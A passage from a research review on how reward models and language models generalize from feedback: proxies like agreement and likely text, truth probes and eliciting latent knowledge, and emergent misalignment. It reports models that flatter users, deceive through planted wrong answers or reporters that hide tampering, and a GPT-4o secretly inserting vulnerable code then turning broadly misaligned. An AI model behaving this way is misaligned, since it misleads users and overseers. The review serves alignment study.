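where S is its accuracy on the test after training on other data, and T is its accuracy when the best available method trains it on examples of the test's own kind. They call T the model's capability. After training on mathematics, the 30B model chose the obedient response 45.6% of the time. Its capability was 91.9%, so its elicitation was about 50%. It could learn to tell obedient responses from disobedient ones, but training on mathematics had not taught it to prefer them.

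The table shows this result and five others for the same model. The "likelier response" column shows how often the model gave the correct response the higher probability before fine-tuning.

| Training data | What the test examines | Likelier response is correct | Accuracy after training | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Obeying despite a reward for disobeying | 48% | 46% | 92% |
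| US history | Giving an unhelpful answer on request | 14% | 12% | 100% |
| Python | Giving a wrong answer on request | 18% | 42% | 95% |
| Python | Rejecting popular misconceptions (*TruthfulQA*) | 41% | 59% | 94% |
| Pattern puzzles | Avoiding a common human reasoning error | 37% | 13% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Not repeating a user's mistake | 52% | 94% | 97% |

An accuracy of 46% doesn't show that the model learned to favour the money, because it may have mixed two concepts or followed an unrelated one. The 12% in the second row is more informative, because a model has to follow some proxy quite consistently to be wrong that often. The proxy was probably helpfulness, which coincides with obedience except when someone asks for an unhelpful answer.

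### Predicting the results from likely text

The best predictor of these outcomes that Clymer and colleagues found was a simple rule: choose the response whose words the model, before fine-tuning, rated as more probable on average. Across the tests, the rule's accuracy correlated with the fine-tuned model's accuracy at 0.7. The fine-tuned 30B model agreed with the rule on 70% of test examples but chose the correct response on only 66%. A forecast that it would always choose the more probable text would therefore have been right slightly more often than a forecast that it would follow instructions.

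Capability barely correlated with accuracy (below 0.07). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because capability was close to 100% on most tests and so varied too little to predict much. Capability that high does rule out the explanation that the model failed mainly on tasks it couldn't learn.

The preference for likely text is surprising in a reward model. Its final layer, which turns activations into a score, starts with random values, so it has no built-in link between "probable" and "good". If the researchers had swapped the labels, the model would have learned the opposite preference.

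The models may have favored likely text because it happened to fit the training labels, but one test gives this explanation only weak support. Disobedient and incompetent responses tend to be improbable, and the likelier response was correct in 78% of training examples for the large shifts and 67% for the targeted ones. If models were learning this cue, they should have relied on it more when it fitted their training data better. But the cue's accuracy on the training data only weakly predicted how much a model's test mistakes overlapped with those of a rule that always picks the likelier response (r = 0.2).

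The researchers also trained models on data in which the correct response was usually the less likely one. A model that learned from this cue should have preferred unlikely text, so its scores would have correlated negatively with likelihood. But the correlation disappeared. The researchers don't treat this as decisive, because some of these datasets were narrow and their correct responses shared obvious wording that a model could have learned from instead.

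Clymer and colleagues suggest, as an alternative, that concepts common in pre-training data are more salient. The model may have learned to recognise, say, a helpful or agreeable character because such characters appear often in that data. Their frequency also makes their words likely, so the model may not be tracking probability itself. Clymer and colleagues say they have only weak evidence for this explanation.

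If likely text is a cue, developers can weaken it by adding examples in which the correct response is improbable. If frequency instead makes concepts salient, a model trained on this balanced data might still learn some other familiar concept, such as agreeing with people. But frequency can't be the whole explanation, since the correlation vanished once the labels opposed likely text.

The amount of evidence needed to reverse the outcome varied sharply between tests. Replacing 6 of 650 training examples with examples from the test's own distribution was often enough, including on a test of repeating a user's mistakes. But in the test that reversed the role of length, the model kept relying on length even when 10% of its training examples contradicted that pattern. It fitted those examples almost perfectly, perhaps by memorising them as exceptions.

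### Looking for the intended concept in activations

Clymer and colleagues also tried to find instruction-following directly in the models' activations. Their best method, mass mean shift, subtracts the average activation for bad responses from the average for good responses to get a direction, then picks whichever response lies further along it.

The GENIES benchmark consists of the 15 hardest shifts. It measures how much each method improves on a baseline of choosing the likelier response, as a share of the model's capability. Mass mean shift improved on the baseline by 12% on average, compared with 4% for ordinary fine-tuning. A method that matched the model's capability on every shift would have improved on it by 48%. On 6 of the 15 shifts, mass mean shift scored close to chance or below it.

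This is unsurprising. If good responses in the training data are also more helpful, more likely and more polite, the difference between the averages contains all of those properties.

Some of the method's advantage may also have come from learning less. On the length test, it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 63 points on this measure, but a random direction beat fine-tuning by 52, so most of the gain apparently came from not learning the misleading rule about length. On the $100 test, every method, including the random direction, did only 1 to 3 points better than choosing the likelier response.

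### Pilot runs on smaller models

A pilot run trains a small model on the planned dataset and tests it on separating examples. Clymer and colleagues checked how well such runs would have predicted the 30B model's accuracy across all 69 shifts.

| Predictor | Correlation with the 30B model's accuracy | Training required |
|---|---|---|
| The 30B model's capability | Below 0.07 | The 30B model, on each test's own kind of data |
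| The 30B model's preference for likely text | 0.7 | None |
| OpenLLaMA 3B's accuracy | 0.74 | A model a tenth of the size |
| LLaMA 7B's accuracy | 0.90 | A model about a quarter of the size |
| LLaMA 13B's accuracy | 0.95 | A model less than half the size |

Pilot runs are the baseline for judging any other forecast. A pilot trains on the actual labels with the actual method, so its result reflects both evidence and extractability without anyone having to measure them. It can also show that none of the listed concepts governs the model's behaviour. A more elaborate measurement is worth making only if it predicts better than a pilot, takes fewer resources, or works where a pilot doesn't.

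The preference for likely text nearly matches the 3B pilot and requires no training, so it is also a useful baseline. Measuring the accuracy of either method requires the test's correct answers, but a developer without them could still use either to predict which response the large model will choose.

The correlations may overstate how reliable pilots would be for a single dataset. The 69 tests range from very easy to very hard, so a predictor can score well by ranking them roughly correctly while getting the cases where two concepts are closely matched wrong. All the models were also within about a factor of ten in size, so there is little evidence that the relationship holds for a model a thousand times larger than the pilot.

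A small model's pilot run could fail to predict what a larger model will learn if size changes which concepts are available. Larger models in these experiments generalized better across the large shifts but not, on average, across the targeted ones, and their mistakes overlapped more with the likely-text rule. A small model may also be too weak to distinguish what a rater believes from what is true, in which case its pilot run gives no evidence about which of the two a larger model would learn.

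Fein and colleagues compared newer reward models from the Skywork family that share a training pipeline. On questions each model could otherwise answer correctly, the 0.6-billion-parameter version preferred a user's wrong answer 43% of the time, compared with 24% for the 8-billion-parameter version built on the same series of base models. A pilot using the smaller model would have correctly warned of a bias towards agreement but overstated it by almost a factor of two. A third model from the pipeline, also with 8 billion parameters but built on Llama, preferred the user's wrong answer 31% of the time, so a pilot should use the same base family as the full-size model where possible.

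### Pre-training still shapes current reward models

Nobody appears to have repeated the 69-shift comparison on current models, but newer experiments support the broader claim that pre-training influences what a reward model prefers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, while Gemma-based models favored words about love and relationships. The underlying language models differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to these words, even before instruction training.

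The researchers then trained their own reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical comparisons and settings. The gap between them narrowed only during about the first third of training on 77,000 comparisons. With a larger dataset, most of the gap was gone after roughly 100,000 comparisons. In a further experiment, models built on Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000 comparisons.

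This experiment provides better evidence than Clymer and colleagues had, because the labels were the same and only the starting model changed. Preference data probably contains few examples that bear on whether freedom is better than love, so the starting model's tendency can persist until enough indirect evidence accumulates. That fits the account in which a learner combines its prior with evidence from the labels. However, the experiment doesn't show that *frequency* in pre-training caused the tendency, and giving one-word answers about values is a very different task from judging whether a paragraph is true.

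*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), by several of the same researchers, tests frequency more directly but more narrowly. It reports that reward models tend to give higher scores to words more common in English. The association appeared in all ten models for a question about the best thing ever, and in seven of the ten for a question about the worst. A preference for common words does not prove a preference for common concepts, but there is no obvious reason for a well-trained reward model to favour either.

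The preference for likely text also appears in language models that act as judges. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), judges favoured responses from their own model family, and controlling for the probability each judge assigned to the text reduced this preference by 61%. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a similar bias in reward models, which rank their own base model's outputs slightly higher than other reward models do, even after controlling for training data.

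Human labels might be partly responsible, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that raters also favour familiar text. But its main finding is that post-training barely changes a judge's preference for predictable writing, which suggests that much of the preference existed before post-training. Fein and colleagues found a smaller effect than these studies might suggest. The correlation between a response's reward and how distinctively it resembled a particular model's writing had an average magnitude of about 0.1, and some models' styles lowered the reward. However, their measure subtracts the likelihood that other models assign to the text, so it could miss a preference for text to which every model assigns a high likelihood.

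### Length, agreement and other proxies today

The best open reward models still use agreement with the user as a proxy, but their bias towards length has partly reversed. Fein and colleagues tested five models, four of them near the top of a leading benchmark. The fifth, an older model, favoured long answers. Developers of several newer models had curated the data to remove that preference, and these models sometimes chose a concise wrong answer over a wordy correct one. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it expressed doubt.

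The five models chose a user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The researchers reduced the biases about length and uncertainty by removing one direction from the activations. This didn't work for agreement, because it also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

Counting how often the training labels favor a proxy is not enough to predict these biases. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, then compared people's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same preference dataset.

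| Feature | How often raters chose the response with the feature, when only one had it | How often reward models disagreed with people on rewritten pairs |
|---|---|---|
| List-like structure | 65.5% | About 15% |
| Jargon | 54.4% | More than 50% |

The labels favoured lists much more than jargon, yet the models departed from human judgment far more over jargon. This is partly because people liked lists too. But the models evidently had a strong preference for jargon even though the labels favoured it only slightly, as one would expect if jargon is easy to extract. The human judgments cover only 100 pairs per feature, and different people may have labelled the original data.

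Bharadwaj and colleagues then added separating examples in which the response with the exaggerated feature lost. This reduced average disagreement with people across the five features they studied from 39.4% to 32.5%, so most of the disagreement remained.

Replacing human raters with a model that follows written principles may not remove the proxy. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled responses according to Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to those labels still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

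### New prompts, new wording and a different kind of reward model

The same base model and the same labels can produce different concepts depending on how the reward is calculated. An explicit reward model, the kind used for InstructGPT, has a separate scoring layer. Another common method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without one. The result contains an implicit reward model, which scores a response y to a prompt x by how much more probable training has made it:

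r(x, y) = β ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

Here π is the trained model's probability, π₀ is the original model's, and β is a constant.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, found that implicit reward models fit their training data about as well as explicit ones but were 3% less accurate on average when prompts or responses changed. To find out why, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds to prefer responses that agreed with a statement over responses that disagreed. Both were 100% accurate on the original responses. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models remained 100% accurate, while the implicit models fell to about 2%.

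They explain this by deriving how one training step changes the score of an unseen response. In an explicit model, the score rises if the response's activations resemble those of the preferred response more than those of the rejected one. Since activations largely encode meaning, the score of a paraphrase of the preferred response rises too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the unseen response uses the same words as the training responses, and training can lower the score of a paraphrase with different words. The derivation assumes that activations stay fixed, but the experiments allowed them to change.

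The difference is smaller on realistic data, and sometimes goes the other way. These averages cover six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
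| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

In the fifth row, two models with nearly identical accuracy on familiar data differ by 47 points on mathematics from another source. As with the debiased BERT models, we could not have predicted this difference from the pre-trained model and the dataset alone. In the last row, models trained to near-perfect accuracy on mathematics were no better than chance at judging chat and code, so the strong transfer between unrelated subjects that Clymer and colleagues found is not guaranteed.

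Other current tests find similar weaknesses. In *RMGAP* (2026), which matches prompts with responses in the style each prompt requests, reward models including recent Skywork versions scored about 65% to 70%. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which replacing some words in responses with random ones lowered a reward model's accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7%. In *GRAM* (2025), reward models that output a score did better on familiar data than ones that generate their verdict as text, but worse on unfamiliar data.

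### When removing one proxy strengthens another

When a developer penalises one proxy, the model can learn another instead. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using a leading reward model and a penalty on length. Responses became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Confidence and accuracy did not change without the penalty, so the penalty caused these changes.

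Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from a fixed set of test responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the reward model to another proxy, even if the evaluator knows the true reward for every response in the set. The difference appears only in the new responses the language model produces when it optimizes the corrected reward. They reviewed 30 published correction methods and found none with enough reported evidence to tell the two outcomes apart.

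Reward models that score alike on fixed tests can produce very different language models. *R-Align* (2026) describes two reward models that scored within one percentage point of each other on three standard benchmarks. When researchers used each to train a language model, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one of the trained models collapsed in general ability, science, coding and instruction-following. A pilot run can catch this only if it includes the reinforcement-learning stage and checks the trained model's own answers for accuracy, length, confidence and agreement.

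## Can a model's idea of truth be told apart from its idea of what people believe?

Researchers can partly separate a language model's representation of truth from its representation of what one character, or people in a past era, believed. No published test appears to separate a model's representation of truth from its representation of what well-informed people believe today, because those people would have to label which statements are true. This matters for forecasting because raters reward answers they believe are true.

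### Why either concept might be salient

A model might learn to represent truth because doing so helps it predict text. For example, it will be better at continuing a worked sum or an encyclopedia entry if it can tell which continuation is correct. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore expect ordinary training to produce internal representations related to truth, even in models that sometimes output falsehoods.

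Linear probes find something like an idea of truth in a model. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B to separate true from false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and right and wrong conduct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each probe scored above 0.95 on its own kind of statement and did well on the other four.

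A model may learn what people believe rather than what is true, because people wrote most of its training text, misconceptions included. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, note that a model predicting internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" that pre-trained models encode as consistency with the majority of their training examples. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) also concedes that truth probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and objective facts.

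Probes that also work on statements about fiction fit this second view. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is not true of the world, but an informed person would accept it as correct.

### Which is simpler to compute?

The report on eliciting latent knowledge compares two kinds of reporter: one translates what a predictor has worked out, and the other simulates what a person would conclude. If the translator reliably needed less computation, developers could favour it by penalising reporters for the computation they use. Christiano and colleagues tried several versions of this idea and found a possible failure in each.

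The first version penalises complexity. Translation can become complicated as the predictor's model of the world grows, so a developer might train a separate reporter for a single question, such as how many people are in a room. To translate, that reporter needs only a few human concepts, while a simulator still needs a model of how people reason. But if the predictor represents the room as physical fields, the translator has to connect fields to atoms, atoms to molecules and molecules to people. It could still take longer to describe than the simulator.

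Penalizing computation time looks more promising. A simulator has to work out what a person would infer from the video, even to answer one question. The translator can look up inferences the predictor has already computed, which may save more computation as the predictor becomes more powerful. However, if the training questions require only easy inferences, simulating a person takes a fixed amount of computation, while translation may involve reading more and more of the predictor's variables. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a dataset with hard enough inferences could give the translator a lasting advantage.

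A third proposal relies on the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor produces its predicted video last. The simulator needs that video, whereas the translator can use earlier results about where the diamond is, so developers could penalise a reporter for using late results. But what people will believe is sometimes settled before what happens. For example, a robber might rig the camera first and then steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can work out that people will think the diamond is safe, even though the theft is still undecided.

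Developers could also compare a reporter's answers across many situations. A simulator would report tampering when a person could see it and deny it in a nearly identical case where a person couldn't. To hide this pattern, it would have to process other cases before answering, which takes more computation, though perhaps still no more than honest reporting would. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a related proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A reporter could satisfy this by using that state as a random seed to pick one of the possibilities a person would consider.

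Each argument depends on facts about the predictor, such as how directly its variables correspond to human concepts and whether it already contains a model of people that a simulator could reuse. Simplicity alone therefore doesn't support a forecast either way, and researchers have to look inside particular models.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to find truth in a model's activations without telling the probe which answers are right. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has five steps:

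1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Run both versions through the model and record the activations.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and the average "No" activation from every "No" version, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.
4. Train a linear probe to turn the two activations into probabilities of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average of [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².
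5. Average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ to get the probability that the answer is "Yes".

The first term in step 4 is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second term is zero when at least one probability is zero, which stops the probe from assigning a probability of 50% to everything. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. CCS's training loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues tried both readings and reported the higher accuracy.

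"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" also argues that truth is salient, because CCS often worked with very few questions and a simpler method did almost as well, with 70.1% accuracy. The simpler method takes the differences between the paired activations and finds the direction along which they vary most, the first principal component.

Farquhar and colleagues showed that a probe can reach zero loss without tracking truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, a probe could set p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when the question has the property, and reverse them when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero, so the loss is zero even though the probe ignores the answers. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe. That depends on which property is most prominent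 in the activations.

To see what that would be in practice, the researchers added distractions to prompts for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and applied CCS and two other methods that use no labels.

| Addition to the prompt | What the probes tracked |
|---|---|
| "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, after a film review | Often the added word, not whether the review was positive |
| A sentence saying that Alice thinks the review is positive, or negative, chosen at random | Alice's opinion |
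| Examples in which Alice names the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company | In almost half the CCS probes, the answer Alice would give about companies; with the other methods, mostly the correct topic |

The last experiment is the most relevant to human simulation, because Alice had not yet given an opinion on the text in question. The probes that predicted her answer must have used something the model had inferred about her. In the second experiment, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, a probe could have succeeded just by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt.

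They also tried questions about common misconceptions without adding a distraction. The probes were more accurate when the prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid myths. If the probes read a fixed store of knowledge, this wording shouldn't matter. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) also reports that asking a model to assess correctness changes the directions that probes find, and that these directions are reliable mainly for recalling facts and become unreliable when the model has to compute intermediate results. A forecaster would therefore have to measure how extractable truth is with the prompts and tasks used in training.

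### Truth in models trained to give wrong answers

Probes trained with labels have done better than CCS at finding truth that a model doesn't state. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. For example, with Bob in the prompt, a sum counted as correct if its first digit was one too high. They built 12 datasets and 96 such models, the largest with 12 billion parameters.

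The researchers trained probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's own answer are the same, so the labels fit both concepts. Bob's prompts, where the two answers differ, showed which one each probe followed. Probes in the models' middle layers usually followed the correct answer, while those in later layers sometimes followed what the model was about to output. The concept a probe learned therefore depended on its layer, even with the same model and labels.

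The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts. When trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%. CCS recovered 54% in that harder test, and only 15% when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. This is some evidence against the idea that a method without labels can improve by using questions nobody can answer.

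The result is good evidence that a model can represent the truth while stating something else. It is weaker evidence that a model represents the truth separately from what people believe, for two reasons. The fine-tuning taught the correct answers as well as the wrong ones, so it may have made truth more salient than it would be in an ordinary pre-trained model. Also, most of Bob's mistakes are not ones people make. One dataset used a natural human error, taking a region's largest city to be its capital, but the models had trouble learning those wrong answers, so its results are too noisy to interpret.

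Ying and colleagues tested a more realistic proxy, agreement with the user. They asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They collected cases where the model switched to the user's answer and matching cases where it kept its own. Probes trained on the five ordinary kinds of truth scored about 0.55 at telling these apart, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on all five kinds plus these cases did well.

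The model's activations contained a direction that worked for both ordinary truth and sycophancy, but the researchers found it only by using labelled examples of sycophancy. Ying and colleagues also found that probes transferred better before chat training. For the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, probes trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the pre-trained models and about 0.6 in the chat models. A developer who tested only the pre-trained model or only the chat model could misjudge how closely truth and honesty towards users are related in the other.

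Other researchers have compared how models represent agreement with a user who is right and agreement with one who is wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) reports that the two representations are similar in a model's early layers but point in almost unrelated directions by layer 25. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) also found them in distinct regions of activation space. Shifting the activations along one direction sharply reduced sycophantic agreement while mostly preserving correct agreement, even though that direction overlapped about equally with both regions. The geometry therefore didn't explain why the intervention was selective, and a forecaster should be careful about inferring behaviour from it.

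Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) come closest to comparing truth with what people in general believe. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, they wrote two sets of false statements for each of 15 historical characters. People of the character's time would have believed the statements in one set, such as that light travels through an ether, and rejected those in the other. Both sets are false, so a probe that tracks only truth should score them alike.

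The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as each character and applied a truth probe on which false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Falsehoods the character would have believed scored 0.43, only 0.05 more than before training, while truths accepted at the time scored 0.86. When challenged, the model defended those falsehoods 14% of the time and the truths 65%. The model could evidently speak as Darwin without treating his mistakes as true. But the character's beliefs did affect the probe's scores a little, because role-play lowered the scores of falsehoods the character believed by less than those of other falsehoods.

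Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones. Its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003), which suggests that the model represents "people then believed it" and "it is true" as different concepts. But the cosine alone is weak evidence. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosines explained only 56% of the variation in how well probes transferred between datasets, while a version that gives more weight to directions along which activations vary a lot explained 98%.

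### When another concept is more prominent than truth

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent test of whether current methods find truth when a dataset contains a competing concept. The methods that used no labels included CCS, principal components, and prompts whose example answers the model had generated itself. Another method trained a probe on an easy task with known answers (judging which of two numbers is larger) and applied it to harder tasks. The tests below used the pre-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B.

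In the first test, each school mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the method had to pick the correct one. The researchers added one cue at a time to a randomly chosen solution, so the cue was unrelated to correctness.

| Cue | How the researchers added it | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | The speaker is unsure but reports that a professor gave the same answer as one solution | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
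| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes sorting activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, to remove prominent features unrelated to knowledge. This correction didn't noticeably help with the professor cue.

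The second test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labelled for accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method tracked leaning. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal-component probes still matched leaning better than accuracy. Similarly, with a prompt about whether an online comment was sexually explicit, nearly every method matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

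Another experiment mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, this time using Llama 3.1 70B for all methods. Ideally, a method would score the opinions near the middle of its truth scale. Instead, every method without correct labels for the task was about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics. A developer without an answer key therefore couldn't use a method's confidence to tell whether it was measuring truth.

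Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One combined many probes, in the hope that some would track truth, and the other added labels from the easy task to CCS. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably.

They suggest that the professor's opinion reduced accuracy the most because it was the most salient cue. However, they inferred its salience from the drop in accuracy and didn't measure it beforehand, so the experiment doesn't test a forecast. Such a test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers know which solution is correct and which has the cue, so they could calculate description lengths for both before running any method, then check whether the cues with the shortest descriptions reduce accuracy the most.

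Apart from salience, the professor cue also differs from punctuation and tense because a professor's answer is normally evidence about what is correct. A model unsure about the arithmetic could therefore lose accuracy by trusting the professor while still trying to judge correctness. In the political test, an 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of the statements are accurate, but their wording often reveals their political leaning.

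Canavan and colleagues didn't test any methods that fine-tune the model, so their results concern what a probe or prompt picks out, not what feedback would teach. The weak-to-strong experiment that put the supervisor's verdict in the prompt did fine-tune its students, and they mostly learned to repeat the verdict. But its labels always matched the verdict, while Canavan and colleagues used either no labels or only labels from an easier task.

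### The shortage of labelled separating examples

Comparing description lengths for truth and human belief requires correctly labelled examples where the two differ, so whoever labels them has to know better than the people whose belief is the proxy. Such examples are scarcest for the questions that matter most, which nobody can yet judge. Farquhar and colleagues add that if the aim is to elicit what the model knows, even the right label is unclear, because no well-defined procedure distinguishes what it knows from what people think it knows.

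Of the four kinds of example that could serve as substitutes, common misconceptions, such as those in *TruthfulQA*, are the easiest to collect. They separate truth from popular belief, which is useful if the raters share the misconceptions. But a model could label them correctly by predicting what a careful person would write, so a short description length for "truth" might show only that informed opinion is easy to extract.

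Questions that people once got wrong and have since settled, like Sturgeon and colleagues' historical examples, have the same weakness if the pre-training text includes the later consensus. Researchers could use only questions settled after pre-training ended, but the model might not know the answers. Truth would then be hard to extract even if the model would strongly favour it on questions it understood. The useful questions are those where the text contained enough evidence for the right answer but people misread that evidence, and there are probably few of them.

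Planting falsehoods in a model gives researchers the most control. Sturgeon and colleagues describe earlier research in which fine-tuning implanted false facts that behaved much like real knowledge, except that those contradicting basic facts about the world were brittle. Experimenters could plant a false belief, attribute it to people in general, and produce as many examples as they needed in which truth and popular belief differ. But their choice of training documents would also affect how salient the belief is. Planted falsehoods are therefore a good way to check whether a measurement predicts what a model learns, but researchers would learn little from them about how salient real human beliefs are.

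The most realistic substitute is to use raters who know less than the available experts. In sandwiching, an approach Mallen and colleagues describe, researchers are limited to annotators less capable than the model, and they judge the results against experts more capable than it. The annotators make real human mistakes, so their errors resemble those in ordinary feedback.

Sandwiching requires a lot of expert labor. To measure how easily a model can extract truth and belief separately, researchers need false answers that the raters accept. If raters are wrong about 5% of answers, and half of those mistakes are accepted falsehoods, experts would have to check about 40,000 answers to find 1,000 examples. Experts could check fewer answers if researchers chose questions likely to mislead people, but the sample would then be less like the feedback the developer plans to collect.

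Researchers could repeat the comparison with increasingly expert raters. If truth remained easier to extract than the raters' beliefs at each level, that would be some reason to expect the same on questions that no expert can judge. But more expert raters would require more checking. If raters were wrong about only 1% of answers, getting the same 1,000 examples would take 200,000 checks, and the checkers would have to know more than the raters.

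## Can a model's activations forecast what a dataset will teach it?

Researchers can use a model's activations to forecast some of what a dataset will teach it, chiefly which traits will become stronger, but their forecasts of how much stronger have often been badly wrong. No published test appears to have used these methods to forecast which of two concepts a model will learn when both fit the same labels. The methods date from 2025 and 2026, and they all start from the model as it was before training on the dataset.

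### Narrow data that teaches a broad trait

One reason to want such forecasts is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to insert security vulnerabilities into code without telling the user. The model then gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports a stronger effect from narrow datasets of ordinary text. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on these datasets gave misaligned answers 18–39% of the time, compared with 6% for a version trained on insecure code. The code version gave incoherent answers 33% of the time, and the text versions less than 1%.

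A dataset of risky financial advice fits at least two rules: give bad advice about money, or give harmful answers about anything. No training example separates them, because every question is about money. A model that had learned only the narrow rule would answer other questions normally, but models trained on this dataset often don't.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements by Soligo and colleagues in which the broad solution was much easier to reach than the narrow one, judged by efficiency and stability. This fits the idea that networks favour solutions with short descriptions, since the narrow solution has to specify a topic as well as a behaviour. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about why models learn the broad solution instead of the narrow one.

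Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice, trying many schedules for the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) to see whether any led to the narrow solution. A run that found it would have fitted the training data as well as the others while answering other questions better. No run clearly did so. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew as the model fitted its training data more closely.

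They also found that a predictor using the original model's activations on a question accounted for 20–50% of the variation in how well the fine-tuned model later answered it. But they fitted the predictor to scores from models they had already trained, then tested it on other questions, so a developer couldn't have used it before the first training run.

Some of the change may come from fine-tuning itself. Zhang and colleagues trained models on people's answers to chemistry questions and found that both the most upvoted and the most downvoted answers produced some broad misalignment, though the downvoted ones produced more. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* therefore pairs each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one. It also cites evidence that the measured misalignment rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same outputs, so a forecast has to specify both the trait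 and the judge.

### Measuring a dataset along a trait direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors in 2025 as a way to represent a character trait, such as sycophancy, as a direction in a model's activations. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, use this version of the procedure:

1. Give the model standing instructions to show the trait, then instructions to show its opposite, and collect responses to the same questions.
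2. Discard responses that are incoherent or don't follow the instructions.
3. At each layer, subtract the average activation for the second group from the average for the first. The result is a candidate vector, v.
4. Add each candidate to the model's activations while it answers new questions, and keep the layer where this strengthens the trait most.

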